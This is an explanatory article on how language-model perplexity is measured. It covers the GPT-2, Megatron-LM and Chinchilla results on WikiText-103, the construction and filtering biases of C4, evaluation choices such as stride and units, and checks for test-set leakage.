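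GPT-2 works with pieces of words, so it can assign a probability to any benchmark file. But its training pages contained "one-dollar" and "8,600", whereas WikiText-103 contains "one @-@ dollar" and "8 @,@ 600". Radford and colleagues therefore used detokenisers to turn the test text back into something closer to ordinary writing. The original file can be reconstructed exactly from the rewritten one, so no information is lost and the probability of the rewritten text can stand in for that of the original. To get a word-level perplexity, the team divided the total loss by the benchmark's own word count.

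The detokenisers lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. With them, the four sizes of the model had these scores:

| Weights | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 29.41 | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 22.76 | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 19.93 | 22.05 |
| 1,542 million | 18.34 | 17.48 |
| Best earlier result | 39.14 | 18.3 |

On WikiText-103, the largest GPT-2 model beat Transformer-XL's record by less than a point. If the detokenisers' gain on this corpus was within the reported range, GPT-2 would have scored between 20 and 22.5 without them, well behind Transformer-XL. In that case, the record depended on how the team formatted the test text.

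The margin was far larger on WikiText-2, although the test articles are the same. Earlier models had only two million words to train on, compared with 103 million for WikiText-103, so GPT-2's web training gave it a much greater advantage. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, GPT-2 did much worse than the best earlier model, with a perplexity of 42.16 compared with 21.8. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the benchmark having the most training text of all and to the shuffling of its sentences, which removes all long-range structure.

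The table also shows how sensitive these scores are to how the text is prepared. The smallest GPT-2 scored eight points better on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103, with the same weights and the same 60 articles. The obvious difference is that WikiText-2 replaces more rare words with the marker, which a model can learn to predict from the preceding text. This can't fully explain the gap, because the largest model scored better on WikiText-103.

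### Megatron-LM, Gopher and Chinchilla

Zero-shot perplexity then fell quickly as models grew. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) at NVIDIA trained models of the GPT-2 design with 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion weights. The models scored 19.31, 12.76 and 10.81, respectively, after a correction for the benchmark's word count.

The smallest of them is almost the same size as the GPT-2 model that scored 26.37. Much of the seven-point difference probably comes from the training data. Shoeybi and colleagues included Wikipedia and removed only the articles in the WikiText-103 test set, so their models, unlike GPT-2, had trained on millions of other articles in the same style. Both results count as zero-shot, but GPT-2's measures how well a model trained on other web pages transfers to Wikipedia, while Megatron-LM's measures how well a model predicts unseen articles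 of a familiar kind.

DeepMind continued the series in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) with Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion weights but four times as much training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reported WikiText-103 perplexities of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla.

The Chinchilla team warned against relying on the comparison. A model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on copies of the test articles, which could lower its perplexity without making it better at predicting new text. The difference between Gopher's perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla's 7.16 is 0.08 in loss. By a rough calculation, Chinchilla would have got about the same score if it had memorised 4% of the test text perfectly and predicted the rest exactly as well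 as Gopher. The test set has 60 articles, so 4% is between two and three of them. This is not evidence that Chinchilla memorised any.

The team therefore put more weight on tests where they considered leakage less of a concern. One was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of them correctly and Gopher 60.0%. WikiText-103 was one of 20 language-modelling tests in the paper, alongside more than a hundred tests of other abilities. OpenAI had already left it out of its GPT-3 results in 2020, because GPT-3's training data contained all the text of the Wikipedia-based tests.

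Developers of the largest models have since mostly stopped competing on WikiText-103. They cited leakage, but the benchmark had also become less informative for them. It covers only one style of writing, and a lower perplexity on 60 polished encyclopedia articles is weak evidence that a model can answer questions or write code, which are the tasks their customers use it for.

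## C4: filtered web pages used for both training and testing

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains text from about 365 million web pages, including news stories, patents and an advertisement for a barbecue class. It is more varied than Penn Treebank and WikiText-103, which each contain one kind of writing. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 at Google to train T5, a model for tasks such as translation and summarisation, and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They wanted to study how the quality and quantity of training text affect such a model, and did not design C4 as a test of prediction.

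C4's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that extracts about 20 terabytes of text from web pages each month. Most of that text is menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. Raffel and colleagues filtered the English pages of the April 2019 crawl from 6.1 terabytes down to 745 gigabytes, about an eighth. T5 did worse on every task when it trained on the unfiltered text. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 71.4 to 68.0. When C4 is the test text, the filters also determine which kinds of writing affect the score.

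### What each filter removes

C4 keeps a page only if langdetect, a program that identifies languages, gives it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English. This removes foreign-language pages, many that mix languages, and some English text that is hardly natural language, such as strings of keywords. C4 perplexity therefore barely reflects how well a model predicts French, or a conversation that switches between English and Spanish. In the build code that once accompanied Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, this check runs last because the other filters can change a page's main language, for example by removing the English menus around a German article.

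C4 keeps only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. This removes headings, menus, captions, table rows and most lists. An example page on the dataset card keeps its title, "Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula!", only because it ends in an exclamation mark. The code accepts only straight quotation marks, so it also deletes lines of dialogue that end in a curly one.

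In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's filters separately on the same April 2019 crawl, after some cleaning of their own. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens, so they left it out of their own corpus.

The rule could raise or lower perplexity, because some of the text it deletes is easy to predict, such as the menu item "Contact us", and some is hard, such as a name in a table. If the deleted 30% had an average loss of 4 and the rest had 2.5, deleting it would lower perplexity from 19 to 12. If the deleted text were easier to predict than the rest, perplexity would rise. The rule also deletes headings that would have helped a model predict the paragraphs below them.

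Raffel and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences. The code counts sentences after deleting lines, so a long page made up mostly of bullet points can also be dropped. These rules probably remove brief product descriptions and forum replies. A model tends to predict the start of a page badly because it has little context there, so dropping short pages should lower the average loss.

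The code also drops pages longer than 190,000 characters, roughly 30,000 words, so C4 has no book-length pages for testing models with very long contexts.

C4's blocklist filter removes any page that contains even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a version of C4 without this filter, so others can work out how much the list removes.

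| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist removes 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The remaining pages are shorter on average and give a model less context, which should raise the loss and partly offset the effect of dropping very short pages. The listed words hardly ever occur in C4, so giving them almost no probability does not raise a model's loss.

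Raffel and colleagues removed pages that contain a curly bracket, because many programming languages use curly brackets and ordinary prose does not. In Penedo and colleagues' test, this filter removed 2.8% of the tokens. C4 perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts computer code, or formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that also uses these brackets.

C4 also excludes pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers put in unfinished layouts. These pages make up less than 0.5% of the tokens. The passage probably appears many times in the training data of most web-trained models, so they would predict it easily, and keeping it would lower perplexity very slightly.

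Two similar rules delete single lines. The first targets the word "Javascript", which appears in warnings that a browser has JavaScript switched off. The second, which is in the code but not in the paper's list, targets phrases such as "privacy policy" and "uses cookies". The first rule removes every paragraph of a JavaScript tutorial that names the language, so a model has to predict the remaining paragraphs without that context.

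According to the paper, C4 keeps only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once, but the code that builds the dataset compares whole lines, which are usually paragraphs, and keeps each on only one page. This removes repeated copyright notices, syndicated news and the company descriptions at the end of press releases from all other pages. A model that has trained on some copies of a paragraph can easily predict another copy, so removing the repeats raises perplexity but makes it a better measure of prediction on new text. The code ignores only capitalization and surrounding spaces when it compares lines, so a paragraph with one changed date counts as new, and near copies can end up in both the training and validation sets.

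### Where the text comes from

Dodge and colleagues found that patents.google.com contributed the most tokens of any website. Another patent site was in the top ten, and the top 25 included Wikipedia, the New York Times, several scientific journal publishers and a stock advice site. The United States hosted 51.3% of a random sample of pages. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, although many websites use servers abroad. An estimated 92% of the text dated from the decade before the crawl.

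Software produced some of the text in C4. Google's patent site uses machine translation for patents that have no English text, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. Dodge and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the translated share, since some of these offices also accept English translations from the applicant. Many older patents were scanned and converted to text by software, which introduced spelling errors and left out words. Predicting these errors well lowers a model's perplexity on C4, just as predicting good prose does.

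### Whose writing the blocklist removes

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the blocklist into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a manual check, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

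The team also estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect | Share of its pages removed by the blocklist | Share of pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These figures are approximate, because a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. Still, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large. If the removal rates are right, the share of African American English was only about 0.11% before filtering, so the blocklist is not the main reason C4 has so little of it.

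Because there are so few of these pages, even very poor predictions on them barely change the average. Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat higher on African American English than on everything else. If those pages are of average length, its overall loss rises by 0.0007 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.007. To find such a weakness, a researcher has to measure the model's loss on the dialect separately.

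The same word list also removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied it to sentences about identifiable people in web pages from August 2024. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in post-colonial countries, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. One reason is that the list targets pornography, and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women in sentences that the word lists and similar filters flagged. C4 may lose a larger share of mentions because it removes the whole page, while the study removed only the sentences with a listed word.

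### Held-out data for some models, a standard corpus for others

Google's code assigns each page to the training or validation part based on its web address. It converts the address into a large number with a hash function and puts the page in the validation part if the number is divisible by 1,000, which effectively selects one page in a thousand at random.

C4 has no separate test set, so researchers normally report perplexity on its validation pages. A developer who has already used those pages to choose a model's settings has no untouched part of C4 left for the final score.

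The C4 validation set comes from the same month and mix of websites as the training set and passed the same filters. A model trained on C4 has learned that every line ends with closing punctuation and that headings are rare. A low validation loss shows that it has learned this collection well, but it may still do badly on other kinds of text. The same pages are also a standard corpus for testing models trained on other data. These models still assign probability to headings and lists, which leaves less for the text that C4 contains. If a model trained on C4 and one trained on other data have the same C4 perplexity, the second may well be better at predicting web text in general.

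Many models are trained partly on C4 or on similar data. Meta, for example, trained its first LLaMA model on a mixture that included C4. Other developers apply similar filters to Common Crawl, so their data can closely resemble C4 without including it.

Penedo and colleagues separately trained models of the same design on FineWeb, a broad collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier rated as educational. The FineWeb model generally had lower perplexity on C4 and social media, while the FineWeb-Edu model tended to do better on WikiText-103 and academic papers. Neither model was better overall, but a ranking on C4 alone would have favoured the one whose training data looked more like C4. The team left any test text in the training data because they wanted to see how well each corpus covered each kind of writing, so some of the differences may come from copies of the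 test pages.

C4 has a similar double role in research on compressing models. For instance, *SEPTQ* (2026) introduces a compression method of the same name that uses 128 random segments of C4 and is also scored on C4 perplexity.

### Versions of C4

Google originally released code for building C4 rather than the finished text. According to the T5 package's page on PyPI, building it takes about 7 terabytes of raw crawl data and 335 days of processor time. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) therefore published a ready-made copy in several variants. The page counts below come from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue and, for Ai2's copy, from Hugging Face.

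| Version | Validation pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| English C4, Google | 364,724 | April 2019 crawl, all filters |
| English C4, Ai2's copy | 364,608 | The same |
| No blocklist, Ai2 | 393,226 | All filters except the blocklist |
| Uncleaned, Google | 1,065,028 | Language check, but no cleaning |
| News-like, Google | 13,855 | C4 pages from news sites |
| WebText-like, Google | 4,486 | Pages shared on Reddit, from 12 months of crawls |
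| mC4, English part | 3,933,379 | Pages from 86 crawls |

The two copies of English C4 differ by 116 validation pages, or 0.03%, which is unlikely to affect perplexity noticeably. The other versions contain substantially different text. mC4, a corpus of 101 languages, is the easiest to confuse with C4. Its English part has more than ten times as many validation pages as C4 and covers many more months. The size of mC4 has also changed, from 9.7 terabytes when Ai2 first listed it to 14 in a later description on Hugging Face.

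Two papers that use Ai2's English C4 may still score different pages. Ai2 splits the validation part into eight files, each with about 45,576 pages according to MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.c4*. The first file alone gives a researcher a large test set of about 19 million tokens. Many evaluations need far less text, but a small random sample adds noise. If a researcher scores 256 random segments and the average loss varies between segments with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the overall loss is 0.03, or about 3% of the perplexity. A difference of 0.3 between two published perplexities near 10 could easily come from the choice of segments. Much of this noise cancels if both models are scored on the same segments.

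The method of choosing segments can also systematically shift the score. *GPTQ* (2022), a paper on model compression, describes a general procedure of joining all the validation texts and cutting the result into 2,048-token segments. On C4, one segment would contain four or five average pages, and the model would repeatedly have to predict the opening of a page from the end of an unrelated one. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) instead reports taking pages from one file, discarding those shorter than 2,048 tokens and cutting a random segment from each of the others. This leaves out most of C4, where the average page has about 430 tokens, but each segment stays on a single page. The same model would probably have a lower "C4 perplexity" by the second method, because it would rarely have to predict text with little context from the same page.

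## Computing a perplexity that can be compared

Perplexity can depend on other decisions besides which pages of C4 to score. Two researchers can run the same model on the same file and get scores that differ by several points without either making a mistake. The calculation has six steps.

| Step | Decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the text | Whether to turn the benchmark's markup back into ordinary writing | Deleting or merging words, which leaves less to predict |
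| 2. Tokenise | Whether to add a start-of-text marker | Cutting the text first, which can split a word |
| 3. Cut into windows | Window length, overlap, and whether documents share a window | Giving many tokens very little context |
| 4. Add up the log-probabilities | Which tokens count | Counting tokens in overlapping windows twice |
| 5. Divide | By tokens, words or bytes | Comparing a score per token with one per word |
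| 6. Exponentiate | None | Averaging perplexities instead of losses |

### Preparing and tokenising the text

Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Shoeybi and colleagues ran detokenisers on the WikiText-103 test text before scoring Megatron-LM, using only reversible rules.

A preprocessing rule that loses information makes the test easier. Lower-casing, for example, merges "May" and "may". If a model gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the merged word could have a probability of 0.05. The loss on "May" would then fall from 3.9 to 3.0, even though the model's predictions had not improved.

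Added text also affects the score. The example code in Hugging Face's guide to perplexity puts two line breaks between rows of the WikiText-2 test file, and the model has to predict those too. The file has 4,358 rows, so this adds several thousand line breaks that are not in the benchmark.

The researcher should then run the model's own tokeniser on the prepared text before cutting it into windows. Cutting first can split a word such as "commission" and leave "ssion" at the start of the next window, where the model would assign it a very low probability.

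### Windows and context

A transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2), so researchers have to cut a long text into windows. Disjoint windows, which do not overlap, take the least compute because each token goes through the model only once. However, the model starts each window without the preceding text. In a full GPT-2 window, the second token has one token of context, the last has 1,023, and the average is about 512.

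Overlapping windows give the model more context. The researcher moves the window forward by less than its full length and counts only the new tokens. The distance moved is called the stride. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context.

Hugging Face measured GPT-2 Large's perplexity on WikiText-2 as 19.44 with disjoint windows and 16.44 with a stride of 512. The weights and the text were the same, so the 15% drop comes from the extra context. This drop is larger than many of the improvements that researchers have published as records.

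A smaller stride gives more context but takes more computation. The table shows the approximate amount of computation for the 270,329 tokens of the WikiText-103 test set, with a window of 1,024.

| Stride | Context for each token after the first window | Windows to process |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (disjoint) | 0 to 1,023 tokens | 264 |
| 512 | 512 to 1,023 tokens | 527 |
| 32 | 992 to 1,023 tokens | 8,400 |
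| 1 | 1,023 tokens | 269,000 |

Shoeybi and colleagues used a stride of 32. They call this an "overlap" of 32, although successive windows share 992 tokens. A reader who took the term literally would use a stride of 992 and get a higher perplexity.

Hugging Face recommends overlapping windows because the result is closer to what a model would score with all the preceding text available. Many evaluations still use disjoint windows. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) cut their test text into disjoint blocks of 2,048 tokens. They acknowledged that a sliding window would give better scores but described their method as standard.

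Either method is fair if it is used for every model in a comparison. But a published score from disjoint windows cannot be converted into one from overlapping windows, because the gain from overlap depends on the text and on how well the model uses distant context. Window length also affects the score. A model that can take in 8,192 tokens may have a lower perplexity than one limited to 1,024 just because it has more of each article as context. That is a real advantage in use, but a researcher comparing the models' training data should give both the same window.

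### Joining documents and marking where they start

Many documents are much shorter than a window. The researcher can score each one alone, or join them end to end and cut up the result. Artetxe and colleagues joined documents with blank lines between them. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, scored each document alone, although they noted that joining was common practice for large corpora. The Pile is a collection of 22 kinds of text, and the choice affects them differently:

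- The average abstract from PubMed, a database of medical research, is about 1,300 bytes long, or roughly 390 GPT-2 tokens. Joining would put about five unrelated abstracts in each window of 2,048 tokens.
- The average book in the largest book collection has roughly 160,000 tokens and would fill about 79 windows. Joining hardly matters, but the stride does.

When a document is scored alone, its first words have almost no context. In a joined text, they follow an unrelated document, which may indicate the kind of text but not the topic. After three patents, for example, a fourth is likely. Joining can also remove context, because a cut can separate the end of a short document from its beginning.

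The result also depends on how the model was trained. Artetxe and colleagues had trained their models on joined documents, so their test matched the format of the training data. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Paloma, scores each document separately and splits long ones into disjoint windows.

The first token of a document has nothing before it. Many models have a start-of-text marker, a special token that can be placed there to give the model something to predict from. Only some tokenisers add it automatically, and a model that always had the marker in training may predict poorly without it. The marker serves only as context, so it should not count as a predicted token.

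Without a marker before it, the first token gets no score. In Hugging Face's example code, this happens only once if the windows overlap, but in every window if they don't. Leaving out one token in 1,024 makes little difference, but the effect is larger for short documents scored separately. Suppose each document has 430 tokens, about the average in C4, with an average loss of 2.5 and a loss of 8 on the first token. Leaving out that token lowers perplexity by 1.3%.

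Researchers also have to decide whether to score an end-of-text marker. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) defines the probability of a complete text to include the probability that it ends where it does. Scoring the marker adds one prediction per document.

### Adding up the loss

Evaluation software often returns the average loss for each window. Before adding these averages up, the researcher has to multiply each one by the number of tokens scored in that window, as Hugging Face's code does. Otherwise a final window with ten tokens would count as much as a full one.

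Perplexity is computed by averaging the loss over all tokens and then exponentiating the average. If two documents of equal length have losses of 2 and 4 per token, the average loss is 3 and the perplexity is 20.1. Averaging their separate perplexities, 7.4 and 54.6, gives 31.0, which depends much more on the harder document.

The same problem can arise when researchers summarise results across several corpora. Artetxe and colleagues report an average perplexity over the Pile's 22 parts. If that is an arithmetic mean of 22 perplexities, a model can improve it most by doing better on the few parts it predicts worst.

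### Dividing by tokens or by words

Shoeybi and colleagues' tokeniser for Megatron-LM split the WikiText-103 test set into 270,329 tokens. Before detokenising, they counted 245,566 words in the test set, three fewer than Merity and colleagues had reported. Earlier models had predicted whole words, so Shoeybi and colleagues divided the total loss by the number of words to make the comparison fair.

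For a model with a perplexity of 10 per token, the conversion works as follows:

1. The loss per token is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3026.
2. The total loss is 2.3026 × 270,329, or about 622,456.
3. The loss per word is 622,456 ÷ 245,566, or 2.535.
4. The word-level perplexity is e to the power 2.535, or about 12.6.

There is also a shortcut:

word-level perplexity = (token-level perplexity)^(tokens ÷ words)

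The exponent here is 1.10. Because the correction is a power, the percentage increase grows with perplexity, from 18% at a perplexity of 5 to 26% at 10 and 35% at 20.

Without this correction, Megatron-LM's results would have looked considerably better. The middle column below reverses the calculation.

| Megatron-LM model | Perplexity per token (calculated) | Perplexity per word (published) |
|---|---|---|
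| 355 million weights | 14.7 | 19.31 |
| 2.5 billion weights | 10.1 | 12.76 |
| 8.3 billion weights | 8.7 | 10.81 |

The best earlier result was a perplexity of 15.79 per word. If the team had divided by the number of tokens instead of words, even the smallest model would have appeared to beat it.

The number of tokens per word depends on the tokeniser and on how the text was prepared. In Paloma, which uses a different tokeniser, the WikiText-103 validation and test sets total 531,103 tokens, or about 1.15 for each of the benchmark's words. At that ratio, a perplexity of 10 per token would be about 14.0 per word.

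Salesforce tells users of the word-level files to replace each line break with an end-of-sentence marker, which then counts as a word. Leaving the test set's 4,358 markers out of the word count would raise the perplexity in the example from 12.6 to 13.2.

Two scores can also be close even though they were computed differently. Hugging Face points out that its 19.44 for GPT-2 Large is close to the 19.93 that OpenAI published. But Hugging Face divided by the number of tokens and used the raw text, while OpenAI divided by the number of words and used detokenisers. At 1.10 tokens per word, a per-token perplexity of 19.44 is about 26 per word. The match is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI used disjoint windows.

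### Bits per byte

Words are hard to count in text such as computer code and in languages that do not put spaces between them. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes two earlier alternatives, dividing by the number of characters or by the number of bytes. Gao and colleagues prefer bytes because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, makes "character" ambiguous. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, whereas the number of bytes in a given file is unambiguous.

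Their formula for bits per byte is:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss per token ÷ ln 2

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits. The result is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of the text using the model, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed byte.

Hugging Face's *WikiText* dataset page lists the word-level WikiText-103 test set at 1,295,575 bytes. In the earlier example, the total loss of 622,456 equals about 898,000 bits, or 0.69 bits per byte. The raw version is less than 1% larger, so using its size would hardly change the result. By the same calculation, the largest Megatron-LM model scored 0.65.

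The byte count should come from the benchmark file, not the detokenised text. Detokenising removes spaces. If it shortened the file by 3%, dividing by the shorter length would give 0.71 instead of 0.69.

The number of tokens per byte must also be measured on the text being evaluated. Gao and colleagues found an average of 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte across the Pile, which includes code and mathematics, compared with 0.209 for the WikiText-103 test set. Using the Pile's average for WikiText-103 would turn a result of 0.69 bits per byte into 0.97.

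Bits per byte removes the effect of counting in different units, but it does not make scores on different texts comparable. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) measured 0.51 bits per character for BLOOM on Python code and 1.79 on Twitter posts. Comparing languages is harder still, because the usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi one.

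Bits per byte does not remove every effect of the tokeniser. A window of 1,024 GPT-2 tokens covers about 4,900 bytes of WikiText-103. With a tokeniser that needed 20% more tokens for the same text, the window would cover only about 4,100 bytes, so the model would have less context. Magnusson and colleagues therefore consider bits per byte a partial solution and prefer to give all models the same vocabulary. A shared vocabulary is practical for researchers who train new models for an experiment, but Magnusson and colleagues use bits per byte to compare existing models.

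If a model predicts the unknown-word marker in place of rare words, its score can be converted into bits per byte of the processed file but not of the original article.

### One text, many tokenisations

A tokeniser normally splits a text in only one way, but the model also gives some probability to the other ways. Chirkova and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can be one token or can be split as c/ab, ca/b or c/a/b. Its full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all four versions.

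Suppose the single token has a probability of 0.0100 and the three other splits have 0.0005 in total. The standard method uses only the first number and gives a loss of 4.61, while the full sum gives 4.56. The other splits can only add probability, so the standard method never underestimates perplexity.

An exact sum is impossible for a long text. If each of 100 words could be split in four ways, there would be about 10^60 combinations. Researchers estimate the sum from a sample of K tokenisations instead:

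P(text) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(Tₖ) ÷ Q(Tₖ)

P(Tₖ) is the probability the model assigns to a sampled tokenisation, and Q(Tₖ) is the probability of drawing it. Dividing by Q(Tₖ) corrects for the sampling method drawing some tokenisations more often than others.

In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) tried this with models trained on news, sampling 128 tokenisations of each document. The table gives their lowest estimates for the English model, in perplexity per word.

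| Test text | Standard tokenisation | Estimated sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 22.62 | 22.56 | −0.3% |
| Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | −0.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | −1.9% |

The effect was largest on the text least like the training data, where the tokeniser's choice is more likely to be poor. Cao and Rimell argue that the standard score partly measures the tokeniser, and that the sum is a better measure of the model. But a model in ordinary use receives the standard tokenisation, so the standard score reflects how well the model and tokeniser work together.

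The estimates can also be less accurate than the figure they are supposed to correct. One of Cao and Rimell's sampling methods gave a perplexity of 61.09 on Wikipedia, which is higher than the standard score, although the perplexity computed from the true sum cannot be. The estimate rose to 63.37 when a repeated word could have a different tokenisation each time. Models predict a repeated word well partly by copying its tokens, and a new split makes copying harder.

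Cao and Rimell's approach works only with one type of tokeniser. Chirkova and colleagues developed a method for any tokeniser and applied it to a small GPT-2 and to BLOOM. Summing over the possible splits usually lowered the loss by less than 0.5%. For GPT-2 the reduction was 0.3% on news, 0.45% on Wikipedia, 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcripts of White House speeches. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, almost no probability fell on splits other than the tokeniser's own. The exceptions were mostly rare, complex words such as "temnospondyls".

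These percentages refer to loss, and the change in perplexity is larger. On Wikipedia, the 0.45% reduction is 0.005 bits per character. At about 5.3 characters per word, that lowers word-level perplexity by roughly 1.8%.

The error matters because it differs between models. On the speech transcripts it was 2.0% of the loss for GPT-2 and 0.2% for BLOOM. The standard method is good enough for most comparisons on ordinary English, but if two models with different tokenisers are within a percent or two of each other in perplexity, the difference could come from the probability that the method leaves out.

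### Tokens that begin with a space

In GPT-2 and many other models, the space between two words is part of the token after it. The token " mat" therefore marks where a word begins but not where it ends, because the next token could be "ron", which would make the word "matron".

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, show that this distorts the probabilities of single words. In "I was a ...", "matron" is far more plausible than "mat". But if "matron" is split into the tokens " mat" and "ron", and a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, "matron" can never be more likely than "mat". Suppose " mat" has a probability of 0.001 and "ron" follows it with a probability of 0.9. The usual calculation gives 0.001 for "mat" and 0.0009 for "matron", so the 0.0009 is counted twice. As a result, the probabilities of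 all possible words can add up to more than 1.

Oh and Schuler and Pimentel and Meister independently proposed the same correction:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) ÷ P(a new word starts before it)

If a new word is almost certain to start before " mat" and has a 5% chance of starting after it, the corrected probability of "mat" is about 0.00005. The probability of "matron" stays near 0.0009 if a new word is very likely to follow it.

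The correction hardly changes the perplexity of a whole text. The chance that a new word starts after one word is the same as the chance that one starts before the next, so these factors cancel throughout the text, except at the two ends. Even if the remaining factors halved the probability of the entire WikiText-103 test set, the loss per word would rise by only 0.000003.

The correction does matter for studies of individual words, such as whether a model predicts names better than verbs. When a word ending is unlikely, the usual method counts part of that improbability toward the next word. The largest errors occur where the model gives a comma or full stop a higher probability than a space.

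Both teams tested how the correction affects predictions of how long people take to read each word, when those predictions are based on a model's word probabilities. Pimentel and Meister found that it improved the predictions slightly, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them worse. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the teams used different statistical methods.

### What to report

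Many published scores lack the details needed to reproduce them. Magnusson and colleagues compared Paloma with four earlier benchmarks, two of which had no requirement for how to handle windows and documents. The other two, the Pile and HELM (a broad set of tests from Stanford University), described their procedures, but HELM's code depended on online access to companies' models, which may change or disappear.

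A report of a perplexity should state:

- **Test text:** the corpus, release and split, and for a sample, how the researcher chose it and how many tokens it has. Paloma aims for a million tokens per source.
- **Preparation:** every change to the text, including detokenisers and added line breaks, and whether the changes are reversible.
- **Tokeniser and markers:** which tokeniser the model uses, whether the text has start-of-text or end-of-text markers, and which of them count towards the score.
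- **Windows:** the maximum length in tokens and the stride.
- **Documents:** whether the model scored them alone or joined, and what separated them.
- **Unit:** whether the score is per token, per word or per byte, with the totals for all three so that readers can convert it.
- **Averaging:** how the researcher combined the results if the score covers several documents or corpora.
- **Adaptation:** whether the model trained on the corpus's training portion, and whether it used dynamic evaluation or a cache during the test.
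- **Leakage:** what the researcher did to find test text in the training data.

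## Checking whether the test text was in the training data

A correctly computed perplexity is still misleading if the model trained on the test text. For example, the WikiText-103 validation set includes Wikipedia's article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the article's opening paragraphs appear almost word for word on web pages in C4. A model that has memorised one of those pages can give each next word in these paragraphs a probability close to 1, which lowers its loss on the article without making it better at predicting a new biography.

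A small amount of such contamination can noticeably lower perplexity. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 on new text and 0.5 on memorised text. If 5% of the test tokens are memorised, the average loss is 2.875 and the perplexity is 17.7 instead of 20.1.

Test text taken from Wikipedia or the web is especially likely to appear in training data. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, so many other sites carry copies, and most developers collect training text from the same web archives that C4 came from.

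Radford and colleagues left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, but doing so does not remove copies of its articles on other sites. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, instead omits the Wikipedia tests. It also omits the One Billion Word Benchmark, much of which was in the training data.

The GPT-3 team kept Penn Treebank because its articles predate the modern internet. Their age makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out, since newspapers put old articles online and the benchmark's prepared files had been on a public web page for years.

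### Near copies in C4

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four corpora for repeated text in two ways. The first method finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in two places. It sorts all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, which puts identical passages next to each other.

The second method looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates how many runs two documents share:

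similarity = runs in both documents ÷ different runs in either document

MinHash estimates this ratio from a short numerical signature of each document, which avoids comparing every pair in full. Lee and colleagues then checked the likely matches and counted two documents as near copies if turning one into the other meant changing less than a fifth of the tokens.

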